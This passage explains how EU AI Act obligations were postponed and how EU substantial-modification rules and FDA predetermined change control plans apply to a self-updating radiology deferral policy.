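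These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.
- Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

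The Commission also has to publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems in use by 2 September 2027.

A policy that keeps learning may change enough to become a new system that needs a new assessment. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* text, changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Recital 128 adds that the assessment must have covered these changes. A provider could therefore specify how far the deferral threshold may move and which categories must always go to a person. An update outside those limits could require a new assessment.

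The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for changing an AI-enabled device together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

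Under the 2024 version of the FDA guidance, manufacturers should also say whether changes will happen automatically and whether they will differ between hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported. Both points matter for a deferral policy that learns from each hospital's radiologists, because the same device would gradually behave differently in different places. The guidance is not binding, and under the 2024 version manufacturers can take another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

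*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission. The rules for newer systems are unsettled. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. AI is also among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Other countries may adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) too, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for them (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).
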